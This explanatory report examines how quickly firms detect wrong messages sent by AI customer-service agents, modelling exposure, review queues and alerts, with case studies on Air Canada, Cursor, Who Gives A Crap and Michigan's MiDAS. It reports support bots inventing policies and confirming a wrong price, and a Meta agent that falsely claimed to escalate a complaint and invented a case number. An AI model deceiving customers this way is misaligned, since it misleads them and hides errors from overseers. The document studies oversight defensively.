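# Human review and anomaly detection for messages that AI agents send to customers

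## How agents message customers and why delay matters

Companies send customers routine messages such as answers to questions, delivery notices, refund decisions and payment reminders. Staff used to write these, or software filled in templates that staff had written. Many companies now use AI agents instead. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, as well as producing text. An *outbound message* is any email, chat reply, text or notice that reaches a customer in the company's name. An agent can send hundreds of outbound messages an hour without a person reading any of them first. If something is wrong in its instructions or source documents, it can repeat the same mistake until someone steps in.

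Companies already commonly use AI agents to message customers. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the messaging company Sinch. Nearly two-thirds had AI agents running, most often for chat and email. 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent because of a governance failure. Oddly, the figure was higher, 81%, among firms that described their safeguards as fully mature. Daniel Morris of Sinch thinks this is because well-monitored firms see their failures sooner. He may be right, but firms with mature safeguards may also simply run more agents, and we can't tell from these percentages which explanation is correct. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so its figures deserve some caution.

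The harm a wrong message does depends partly on how long it goes uncorrected. A customer who is given the wrong return deadline at 9:00 and gets a correction at 9:20 has usually lost nothing. If the correction comes six weeks later, she may have missed the real deadline, and so may everyone else who asked the same question in the meantime.

### From question to reaction

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to ask how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The agent looks up her order, retrieves a returns policy page that the shop replaced last month, and drafts a reply that gives her 60 days instead of the current 30. The shop can still catch the error before sending the reply, during a short hold, after sending it, or when she complains.

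Before the reply goes out, a program can check it or a person can read it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in live use, with checks at every turn on whether the agent has enough context and evidence to answer. Such checks should stop a reply that has no source, but they might well pass the headphones reply, which has an old one. An *approval gate* holds a message or action until a person or a program approves it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the activity log of a company email agent with such a gate. The agent finished its draft and waited for the person who had started the task. That person asked for a different event date, and the agent began a new draft.

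Even after approval, the software can hold a message for a few minutes before sending it. If someone notices a mistake and cancels the message during that time, the customer never sees the mistake and gets a slightly slower reply.

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how easily a firm can undo them. It classes a draft for a person as "fully reversible" and a notice to a customer as "hard to reverse". The shop can delete a draft, but once the reply has gone, it can only send another message and hope that the customer reads it.

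The shop may still find the error itself, through sampling or a monitor. *Sampling* means reviewing a chosen fraction of messages, usually after they are sent. A *monitor* is a program that checks messages or their consequences and raises an alert. Either may rely on an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output against stated criteria.

If nobody at the shop notices the error, the customer eventually will. On day 45 she tries to return the headphones, the shop refuses, and she complains. This is the slowest way to find the error, and it can fail, because her complaint may go to the same chat agent that made the error. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the example of a customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite reply from a chatbot that never passes the message to the team that handles disputes. That chatbot lacks *escalation*, the transfer of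 a conversation from the agent to a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes an agent whose operators send unresolved conversations to human support. This is sensible, but a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to continue the conversation.

A check only helps if it recognises wrong messages, wherever it sits. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of wrong messages that a reviewer who reads them recognises as wrong. Published results do not always include this figure or its equivalent for software. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team, and reports accuracy above 95% for filters that look for made-up content in the agent's replies. The filters may be very good, but accuracy alone cannot establish that, because if 5% of replies are wrong, a filter that passes every reply is 95% accurate and catches none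 of the wrong ones.

### Four intervals in the life of an error

Engineers who run large online services split an outage into stages and time each one. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Martin Check, an engineering manager at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, describes three stages. Time to detect runs from when customers first feel the problem until an operator can see it. Time to engage then lasts until the right engineer is working on it, and time to fix lasts until that engineer has ended the harm to customers.

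The same division works for wrong messages, with one addition:

- *To notice:* from the first wrong message to the moment someone responsible recognises the error. This interval alone is the *detection delay*.
- *To confirm:* until staff know whether they have one odd reply or a fault that repeats, and whose job it is to deal with it.
- *To stop:* until the agent sends no more messages with the error, because someone has switched it off, repaired the source document or taken the topic away from it.
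- *To correct:* until the customers already misled have heard the truth and the firm has put right what it can.

Azure's scheme has no separate stage for correction, since an outage is largely over for users once the service works again. But a wrong message keeps misleading its reader after the agent is turned off. To correct it, the firm must also find out who received what. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes structured logs of every model call, tool call and decision, which make this search possible. A firm without such logs may have to write to every customer who used the service that month.

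Noticing is often the longest of the four. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that sends its owner digests and replies over messaging apps. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu estimates that detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. In the 13-hour case, the agent answered every message with a code word that another part of the system deleted in transit, so the owner received nothing. In another case, an error page leaked into the agent's working notes, and the agent reported it to the owner as a crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks raised no alarm during most of these incidents. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures.

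These numbers call for caution because Wu studied one system with one operator and included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, which makes detection look slow. The 60-day failure was a broken backup, not a message. For failures in which the model made things up, Wu gives a range of hours to days, which is still long for an agent that writes to customers around the clock.

Check reports a similar pattern at Azure, where detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did. Part of that gap may arise because monitoring misses the obscure outages, which would take longer to find anyway. GitLab, a software company, aims to detect more than 80% of its most serious incidents internally and to get average time to mitigation under 30 minutes, according to its *Incident Metrics*. However, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report from Google, Davidovič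 uses simulated incidents to show that mean recovery and mitigation times are a poor guide to whether a firm is improving.

### Counting the wrong messages

*Exposure* is the number of wrong messages that go out before the firm stops the agent. Suppose that an agent sends 200 messages an hour and that 5% of them are wrong, which makes 10 wrong messages an hour. Let D be the time from the first wrong message until the firm stops the agent. Then:

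exposure = rate × error share × D

If D is 3 hours, exposure is 30 messages. If D is 16 hours, roughly the gap between the end of one working day and the start of the next, it is 160. If D is three weeks, or 504 hours, it is 5,040.

D includes the time taken to notice an error, confirm it and stop it, and all three count equally in the formula. A firm that notices an error in ten minutes but then spends a day arguing about who is responsible for the agent does little better than one that notices the error the next morning.

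The formula assumes that message volume and the share of messages with errors are both constant. Real errors are less evenly spread. An outdated returns policy misleads only people who ask about returns, and the error share can jump from nearly zero to a large fraction in the minute after someone edits the agent's instructions. The 5% is used for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of how often agents are wrong.

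### When harm grows faster than the count

Exposure is a count of messages. The harm they do depends on what happens to each customer afterwards, and different assumptions about that give very different totals. The models below are calculations from assumptions, not findings about real incidents.

Some losses are complete when the message is sent, as when an agent wrongly grants a $20 credit and the firm honours it. Harm is then $20 times exposure, or $600 after 3 hours and $3,200 after 16. This is the *linear* model, in which doubling the delay doubles the harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) in effect adopt it in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs of a deployed language model. Their cost per request is the cost of running the model, of retries and of human review, plus, for each kind of failure, its probability multiplied by the damage it does. The damage figure does not depend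 on how long the failure goes unnoticed. They leave out some harms, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, because they see no defensible way to price them, and set a maximum probability for these instead.

Other losses grow for as long as the customer remains misled. For example, someone who wrongly believes that her account is frozen goes without it until she learns otherwise. We can measure this loss in customer-hours, where one customer misled for one hour counts as one. If the agent misleads 10 customers an hour and stops after D hours, the first has been misled for D hours and the last for almost none, so the average is D/2. Multiplying that by the 10 × D customers misled gives a total of 10 × D²/2, which is 45 customer-hours after 3 hours and 1,280 after 16. A delay about five times as long therefore causes about 28 times the harm. This *quadratic* model assumes that every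 customer loses at the same steady rate and that none of them discovers the truth on their own.

Those totals count only the hours until the agent stops, so they understate the harm if the correction comes later. If it takes another C hours to arrive, every misled customer waits C hours more, and the total rises by 10 × D × C. If the correction for the 3-hour incident takes a day, the total is 765 customer-hours instead of 45, nearly all of them after the agent is off. Taking one hour off D would save 265 customer-hours, against 30 for an hour off the correction, because a shorter D also means that the agent misleads fewer people. But the correction can be shortened by many more hours, and sending it in 4 hours instead of 24 would save 600 customer-hours.

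Customers may also pass the error on, as users of the code editor Cursor did when they repeated online a policy that its support bot had invented. Suppose that each misled person misleads one more every ten hours, on average. The number misled then grows like compound interest with regular deposits, and after D hours it is 100 × (e^(0.1 × D) − 1), where e is about 2.718. That gives 35 people after 3 hours and about 395 after 16, compared with 30 and 160 when nobody passes the error on. This *exponential* growth can last only until there are too few people left who might believe the error or somebody posts a correction; after three weeks, the formula would give an impossible 24-digit number. Until then, switching off the agent does not stop the growth, because customers are spreading the error themselves.

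Statisticians who design alarms use similar penalties for delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for raising an alarm soon after a process changes. The traditional penalty rises in proportion to the delay, but an exponential one suits cases in which damage compounds, as financial losses can. The faster harm grows, the more false alarms a firm should accept to get an early warning.

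### Gates, sampling and alerts

The reviewer's time is the easiest cost of human review to estimate. Suppose a reviewer spends a minute on each message, at a cost of 50 cents. If 5% of messages are wrong, the reviewer reads 20 messages, costing $10, for each wrong one. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong messages, each error caught costs $20. Reading every message is therefore worthwhile only if the average wrong message does more than $20 of damage, before counting the customers' wait. Abbas and colleagues would keep human review for cases where the likely reduction in harm justifies the labour and delay. In customer support, they suggest that an agent might draft the explanation of a refund but have to pass a separate check before issuing it.

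An approval gate works before the customer sees anything, so a wrong message that it stops adds nothing to exposure, but customers wait longer for replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending emails among the actions that should need explicit human confirmation. If an agent writes 200 messages an hour and three reviewers each need a minute per message, they clear 180 an hour, and 160 messages are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. By Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to review queues, delay equals backlog divided by throughput, here about 53 minutes. With a fourth reviewer, the average wait is about one minute under the queueing formula in *SARC* (2026), which assumes random arrivals and variable review times. But if reviews take 72 seconds instead of 60, four reviewers have no spare capacity, and under the same formula the wait grows without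 limit. Faster reading would shorten the wait, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried approval requests make reviews worse. Hsu and colleagues therefore judge a gate by its approval log, and if reviewers pass everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues no longer count the agent as one whose actions a person approves.

Sampling doesn't make customers wait, and it needs few reviewers. A reviewer who reads 5% of the 200 messages sent each hour reads ten, which takes about ten minutes. On average, one wrong message appears in the sample every two hours, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of one half recognises one every four hours. By then about 40 wrong messages have gone out. With the same reviewer and sample, a rarer fault that affects one message in a thousand would take more than eight days on average to find. The drawbacks of sampling therefore fall mainly on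 the customers who receive wrong messages before the reviewer finds one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that managers who review only a system's overall performance can oversee large volumes but notice harm to individuals late.

Alerts cost little per message because a program does the watching, and they work at night. Their characteristic drawback is the *false alarm*, an alert or hold when nothing is wrong. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard formulation of the tradeoff, in which the best alarm rule minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each unit of expected delay. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to when software should call an engineer, includes an example of an oversensitive rule. An alert that fires whenever the error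 rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still meets its monthly target. Averaging over 36 hours removes many of those alerts, but a complete outage then takes about two minutes to register instead of less than a second. Two minutes would be excellent for wrong messages, but Google's alerts count only failed requests. They would miss the headphones reply, which the agent delivered promptly, in good English, with a source. To catch it, a monitor must compare the text with the current policy or watch for consequences such as a rise in refused returns, which would begin a month after the first wrong reply.

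## Three support bots that stated false terms

The headphones reply is invented, but three real firms have sent customers replies with the same kind of mistake, and in each case a customer found it. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that the airline did not offer. A support bot at Cursor, the code editor, made up a rule that each customer could use only one device. At Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, an AI agent confirmed a price rise that was a typing error.

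### Air Canada's bereavement refund

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled on one such case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. Its chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada refused applications made after the trip. The chatbot's reply linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule.

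The dispute then took 15 months (all amounts are in Canadian dollars):

- *November 11, 2022:* Moffatt also telephoned the airline, where a representative put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after the trip. Moffatt booked the outward flight for $794.98.
- *November 16:* Moffatt booked the return flight for $845.38, still relying on the chatbot's answer.
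- *November 17:* Moffatt applied for the reduced fare.
- *December 2022 to February 2023:* Moffatt emailed the airline repeatedly to ask for a partial refund.
- *February 5, 2023:* Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply.
- *February 8:* A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.
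- *February 14, 2024:* Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02.

Eighty-nine days passed between the chatbot's reply and the representative's admission. That is the best available estimate of the detection delay, but the true delay could be longer or shorter. The chatbot may have given other passengers the same answer before Moffatt asked, and someone at the airline may have spotted the mistake before February without telling Moffatt. The airline admitted the mistake three days after it received the screenshot. A firm that stores its chatbot's conversations can open the transcript at the first complaint instead of waiting for the customer to send a screenshot.

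Moffatt's application was a clue to the chatbot's error. It reached the airline after the outward flight and a day before the return, and it relied on a rule that did not exist. A clerk who asked Moffatt where the rule came from might have found the error that week. However, people also apply for refunds just in hope, so one odd application would not have stood out.

Rivers did not record when Air Canada corrected the chatbot or whether anyone else received the same answer, so we cannot estimate how many passengers received it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. If it picked from scripted answers, as many chatbots did in 2022, every passenger who asked the same question would have received the same wrong reply.

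### Why the airline had to pay

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, quotes "responsible for its own actions" as the airline's argument, but the words are the tribunal's paraphrase.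 Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on a linked page. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares. This defence failed too because the airline described the terms to the tribunal but never supplied a copy.

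The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. It meant the damages to equal the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. The decision seems to contain two adding errors of $10 each. Based on the fares and taxes it lists, Moffatt paid $1,640.36 and should have paid $969.48, which would make the damages $670.88.

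This ruling may have limited reach. It is a small-claims decision from one Canadian province, and the airline was represented by an employee who did not provide the contract it relied on. A better-prepared company might have more success with a disclaimer in its terms. Still, Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's commentary on the case, advises companies to expect that a chatbot's advice will most likely bind them, whether or not it is accurate.

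*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article published at Syracuse University, discusses another legal basis for the same result, apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a firm can be bound by someone it has allowed to appear to speak for it. A bot's actual authority comes from its scripts and protocols, while its apparent authority comes from what the firm shows the customer, such as a branded chat window and an official customer-service role. Rivers's reasoning relied on negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the firm took reasonable care, so a firm could defend itself by describing its gates and samples. Even good checks would not obviously help against a claim of apparent authority, which depends on how the bot looked to a reasonable customer.

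Even under negligence, Rivers did not say how much care would have been enough, so we can't tell from the decision whether reading 5% of replies would have satisfied the tribunal. Manatt suggests that firms regularly compare the information they give their automated systems with their posted policies, and have a formal procedure for staff who find a discrepancy. Air Canada seems to have needed the procedure at least as much as the comparison, because its representative recognised the mistake in February 2023 and the airline still had not settled the claim 371 days later.

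### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, developers who used Cursor on several computers found that logging in on one machine logged them out of the others. A customer with the Reddit username BrokenToasterOven emailed support to ask why. An AI bot called "Sam" quickly replied, describing one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. The customer did not suspect that Sam was a bot.

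The customer posted about this on Reddit. CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a copy of a report from the technology news site Ars Technica, is dated Thursday, April 17, and says the trouble began on Monday, which would be April 14. Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), another copy of the same report, says the company's denial came three hours after the post. Because both copies have the same source, they do not confirm each other. The full detection delay is those three hours plus the unknown time between Sam's email and the post.

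Readers of the post took it as official confirmation that Cursor had changed its terms, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes a customer who ran ten machines at once and did not want to buy ten subscriptions. A Cursor representative then replied in the thread that users could work on several machines, and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The representative also mentioned a recent change to the security of login sessions. Fortune reported that Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder, acknowledged the mistake on Reddit. He later apologised on the discussion site Hacker News.

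We do not know how many customers Cursor lost. Fortune mentions reports of cancellations without a count, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, says only that the incident "reportedly led to" them. Some people who announced that they were leaving may have stayed after reading the denial, and others may have left without announcing it. We also do not know how many customers received the false policy from Sam, because Ars Technica's report follows one customer's email, while Fortune describes several customers who asked support and got the same explanation. Far more people probably read the policy on Reddit.

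Sam's email also hid a technical fault. The customer had in effect reported a bug, which a person in support might have passed to the engineers. Sam instead described the logouts as intended behaviour, which gave the customer no reason to report them again. If BrokenToasterOven had accepted the answer and bought a second subscription, Cursor would have learned about neither the false policy nor the fault. Even the public complaint was an unreliable way to alert the company, because moderators of the Cursor forum on Reddit later deleted the customer's message, according to AI Global Tech (2025).

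eWeek reported that Cursor fixed the logout fault, apologised and gave refunds. Cursor also began to label its AI replies, which addresses a complaint recorded by AI Global Tech that the bot had a human name and was not identified as a bot. A label would probably have helped on Reddit, where readers might have been slower to treat an AI reply as a company announcement. But it would not have prevented the false statement, and the Air Canada case gives some reason to doubt that it would have stopped customers from believing it. Neither side in that case claimed that Moffatt had been chatting with an employee, yet Moffatt relied on the chatbot and Rivers found that reasonable.

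### Who Gives A Crap's price per roll

The Australian business site SmartCompany first reported the Who Gives A Crap case in July 2026. Mitchell retold it on July 13. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* followed on July 14 and placed the controversy in the previous week. Neither account dates any of the messages, so only their order is clear.

Simon Griffiths, a cofounder, emailed most of the company's customers to say that prices would rise by "a few dollars". One customer instead received an email announcing that a bamboo toilet paper subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The new price was correct, but 24 was a typo for 48. The real increase was about 5%, from $1.38 to $1.45 a roll. With the typo, it appeared to be 111%, to $2.90.

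The customer replied to the email to question the increase. An AI agent, answering as the "Customer Happiness Team", said the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls at $69.50 and apologised for "unclear messaging". The company later learned what had happened. A spokesperson told SmartCompany that it had "immediately shut down" the agent, emailed the customer a correction, and found and fixed the root cause. The company is still deciding what part AI will play in its customer support.

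The published facts do not establish CXM's conclusion that the company caught its mistake quickly. "Immediately" describes the time between learning of the error and switching off the agent. Nobody has said how long the company took to learn of the error, or who told the company. The customer may have written again, or SmartCompany may have asked for comment. If it was SmartCompany, the detection delay would include the time a journalist took to pick up the story.

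The company also hasn't explained why the agent confirmed the wrong price, so any account is a reconstruction. To tell the customer whether the email was right, the agent needed a price from a source independent of the email, and it may not have had one. If it had only the email thread, it could only repeat the figures there. It may instead have looked up the customer's subscription and found the same typo, because the email had been filled in from that record.

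In the Who Gives A Crap exchange, the agent's error seems more likely to have come from relying too much on the company's own email than from trying to please the customer. CXM instead attributes such errors to agents' tendency to agree with people rather than admit doubt, and Mitchell similarly describes general-purpose language models as built to please users. This may be part of the explanation, but the customer was unhappy with the price and would have been pleased to hear that it was a mistake. An agent built only to please would have had every reason to look for one.

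Whatever the cause, the reply made the error more convincing. The customer had asked about one strange email and now had two messages from the company that agreed with each other, so even a careful person would reasonably stop checking. The company's own records may have been just as misleading. CXM notes that a hedged answer looks like a failure to managers who measure how many queries an agent resolves. By that measure, a prompt and confident confirmation counts as a success. A member of staff who read the same question might well have found the halved number of rolls odd and discovered the first error.

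None of the accounts mentions a financial loss to the customer, but the company could easily have lost a subscriber over a price it never intended to charge.

### Complaints as a means of detection

The table sorts the three cases into the four intervals from the previous section.

| Interval | Air Canada | Cursor | Who Gives A Crap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To notice | 89 days from the first known wrong reply | About 3 hours from the Reddit post | Unknown |
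| To confirm | Same day as the admission | Same reply as the denial | Unknown |
| To stop | Unknown | Unknown | "Immediately", by the company's account |
| To correct | A further 371 days until the order to pay | Public denial at once; refunds undated | Correcting email, undated |

Several of the cells are blank because firms rarely publish these times. Most of the gap between three hours and 89 days probably comes from how soon each customer could see that something was wrong. Cursor's users already worked on several machines, so a one-device rule contradicted what they did every day. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot until the airline withheld the refund.

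This suggests that complaints are slowest to reveal errors in the customer's favour. Customers told of a harsh new rule may object at once, but those told of a generous one have no reason to complain unless the firm refuses to honour it.

A simple model shows how many people a firm may mislead while it waits for a complaint. Suppose that each misled customer has a chance *p* of complaining to a person who recognises the error, independently of the others. On average, the firm then misleads 1/*p* customers up to and including the one whose complaint works. Suppose also that customers take a time *L* to find out that they were misled, and that the agent sends *r* wrong messages an hour in the meantime. Expected exposure is then:

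exposure = 1/*p* + *r* × *L*

If one misled customer in 50 complains effectively, and customers discover the error at once, the firm can expect to send 50 wrong messages, which takes five hours at ten an hour. But if customers need six days to discover the error, which is how long Moffatt took just to apply for the refund, the second term adds 1,440 messages. Making it easier to complain raises *p* and shrinks the first term, but doesn't reduce the 1,440. These numbers are illustrative, and real customers do not complain independently, since one angry post can prompt many others.

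The chance *p* also depends on whether the complaint gets past the agent. Mitchell recounts that in April 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change the name on his Facebook page. He sent Meta's support agent dozens of messages over several days and repeatedly asked for a person. The agent told him it was escalating his request and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had invented the number, it replied that it had and that no ticket existed. A less suspicious customer would have kept waiting for a response. In the model, if the agent blocks half of the complaints that would otherwise have worked, *p* halves and the first term doubles to 100 messages. This is one practical argument for requiring companies to give customers access to a person.

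Customers can bypass the agent by complaining in public. BrokenToasterOven got an answer from a human at Cursor in about three hours, while Moffatt's private emails went on for months. But anyone who reads a public complaint may believe the error it contains, as the Cursor users did.

Customers catch problems that firms would not think to look for. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had given its shopping assistant, Olive, a script that led it to talk about its mother. Woolworths removed the script "as a result of customer feedback", according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026). It makes sense for firms to read complaints quickly and use them to detect problems, but complaints are a poor substitute for checks that work before the customer has lost anything.

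Liability only partly corrects a firm's incentive to wait for complaints. Moffatt had paid for flights and so could claim damages. A Cursor user who cancelled, or a subscriber who worried about the price of toilet paper, would struggle to show a loss under the test Rivers applied. A firm therefore has a legal reason to look for promises that are too generous, but its main reason to look for terms that are too harsh is the risk of losing customers.

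### Which checks would have worked

Customers found all three errors before the firms did. The accounts contain no sign that any of the bots sent an unusual number of messages. Each answered a question with one reply, so a monitor that only counted messages would probably have missed the errors. The firms could more plausibly have caught them by comparing replies with the policy text, requiring human approval for any stated change of terms, or setting an alert for when many customers ask about the same subject. No one has tested these checks on the actual replies, so the following assessment of them is a judgment.

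Comparing Air Canada's reply with the policy text would very likely have caught the error. A program could have extracted the claim that passengers may apply after travelling, opened the page the reply linked to, and asked an LLM judge whether the two agreed. The page directly contradicted the claim. Mitchell reports that many suppliers now offer an agent of this kind, which checks a reply before it reaches the customer.

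Cursor had no policy on devices to compare the reply with, so the check would instead have had to hold any reply that stated a rule without a source. That would probably have stopped Sam's email, but it would also hold correct answers whenever the company's documentation is incomplete, as it often is at a young software company. The check could also have missed the email, because Cursor had changed the security of its login sessions, and a lenient judge might have accepted a note about that change as support for the one-device rule.

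For Who Gives A Crap, whether the program would have caught the error depends on which records and details it compares. The University of Sydney explains, in connection with Olive's pricing errors, that language models have no access to current prices unless the firm connects them to a live database. A comparison with the live subscription record would have exposed the typo if it was only in the email, but the reply would have passed if the record contained the typo too. The program would also have had to compare the number of rolls, because the price of $69.50 was correct and the increase of $3.50 fitted Griffiths's "a few dollars".

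**Approval for any stated change of terms.** Here the order is almost reversed. The Who Gives A Crap reply explicitly announced a change, so even a crude filter would have sent it to a reviewer. It is less certain that the reviewer would have caught the error. A reviewer who compared the draft with the customer's email would have seen matching figures and approved it. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to notice the halved quantity or open the price list. The same approval step could have been applied earlier, to the email with the typo, but a reviewer who approved only the template would not have seen the wrong figure in one customer's email.

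The other two replies did not look like changes. Air Canada's chatbot described its refund as an existing arrangement, and Sam's email presented the one-device rule as part of the product's design. To catch them, the gate would have to hold every message that makes a statement about prices, refunds or rules. If one in ten of an agent's 200 hourly messages does so, a reviewer who needs a minute for each spends 20 minutes an hour on them. That is manageable during the day. At night, the firm must either pay a reviewer to work or make customers wait until morning, which may be too late for someone like Moffatt, who was booking a flight for the next day.

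**An alert on repeated questions** suits the Cursor case best. The logouts affected people who used several machines, so questions about them may well have arrived in a cluster. The alert would have pointed to the technical fault, and anyone who opened the conversations to investigate would have seen Sam's explanation. But this would have improved on what happened only if the alert had fired and someone had responded before the problem came to light on Reddit.

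An alert on the number of customer questions would have done little for Moffatt, because people ask an airline about bereavement fares all year round and the number would not have changed when the answer was wrong. A rise in applications from passengers who had already flown would have been a better signal, although a later one. The alert might have made things worse for Who Gives A Crap. A price rise leads many customers to ask about prices, so staff would have expected the alert, dismissed it, and had no particular reason to open the one conversation in which the number of rolls was wrong.

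CXM proposes a narrower trigger that fits the toilet paper case much better. When a customer disputes a stated fact, the agent should check it again in the source system, and hand the conversation to a person if it cannot. CXM adds that most quality tests check whether the first answer is right, and fewer check how the agent responds when a customer disputes it. Many customers will dispute a genuine price rise, so sending all of them to staff would be expensive. A program could make the second check and pass on only the cases where the figures disagree or the source is missing, but it would still need a source without the typo.

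## Michigan's automated fraud notices, 2013–2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, software at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. The software, called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. In a lawsuit over MiDAS, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But for about 22 months it sent notices with serious consequences, many of them without human review, and the state later checked them. The case therefore shows the effects of a long delay more fully than the three chatbot cases can.

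### From a mismatch to a debt

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the weeks for which people had claimed benefits. Some employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

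When MiDAS found a mismatch, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they didn't reply, the software's rules led to a finding of fraud. According to the Sixth Circuit's 2023 appeal ruling in the same litigation, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant replied on time.

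The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (2021) reproduces the complaint from a class action led by Grant Bauserman, a former claimant. The complaint alleges that the agency posted questionnaires to claimants' accounts on its website without notifying them by email or letter, and did not explain what it suspected. It also alleges that some claimants did not see the questionnaires in time because they had already found work and stopped logging in.

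After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the benefits. The claimant had 30 days to protest. If she did not pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and up to 25% of her disposable earnings.

Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, went through most of these steps. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the agency notified him in July 2014 that he owed $8,302. Broe said he missed its messages because he had a job and no longer opened his account. He appealed in April 2015, and the agency rejected the appeal as late. In May it took his tax refunds, $1,321 in total according to the complaint. In November it reversed its findings, and it later returned the money.

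This design is weak because a claimant who doesn't respond may be guilty or may not have read the message. Sending more notices helps only if each has an independent chance of reaching the person. Suppose that 30% of claimants never open their accounts. Three messages to the account would miss all of them, whereas three independent attempts that each miss 30% would together miss fewer than 3% of claimants. An AI agent that emails a customer about an unpaid bill, gets no reply and adds a late fee could repeat Michigan's mistake. It would be safer for the firm to try another channel or pass the case to a person.

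### Grant Bauserman's account

Bauserman lost his job at Eaton Aeroquip in September 2013 and received benefits until March 2014, when he started work in another state. At the end of that month, Eaton paid him a bonus for work he had done before he left. According to one of his letters, the agency treated the bonus as if he had earned it in equal weekly amounts from January to March.

| Date | What the agency did | Amount demanded | Money taken so far |
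|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2014 | Posted a questionnaire to his online account | None | None |
| December 3, 2014 | Issued findings of overpayment and fraud | $19,910 | None |
| February 13, 2015 | Sent a statement that included $40.59 in interest | About $19,951 | None |
| June 2015 | Took his federal and state tax refunds | The remaining balance | Both refunds |
| September 30, 2015 | Declared both findings void | None | Both refunds |

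He discovered the questionnaire in late November and answered it on December 1. Eaton also told the agency he had not worked there while he was receiving benefits. The agency issued its findings two days after his answer. He appealed the fraud finding online the next day, then sent letters in January and March with proof from Eaton. The complaint says the agency answered none of his letters. The March letter came with a pay stub for the bonus, so anyone who read it could probably have settled the matter that day.

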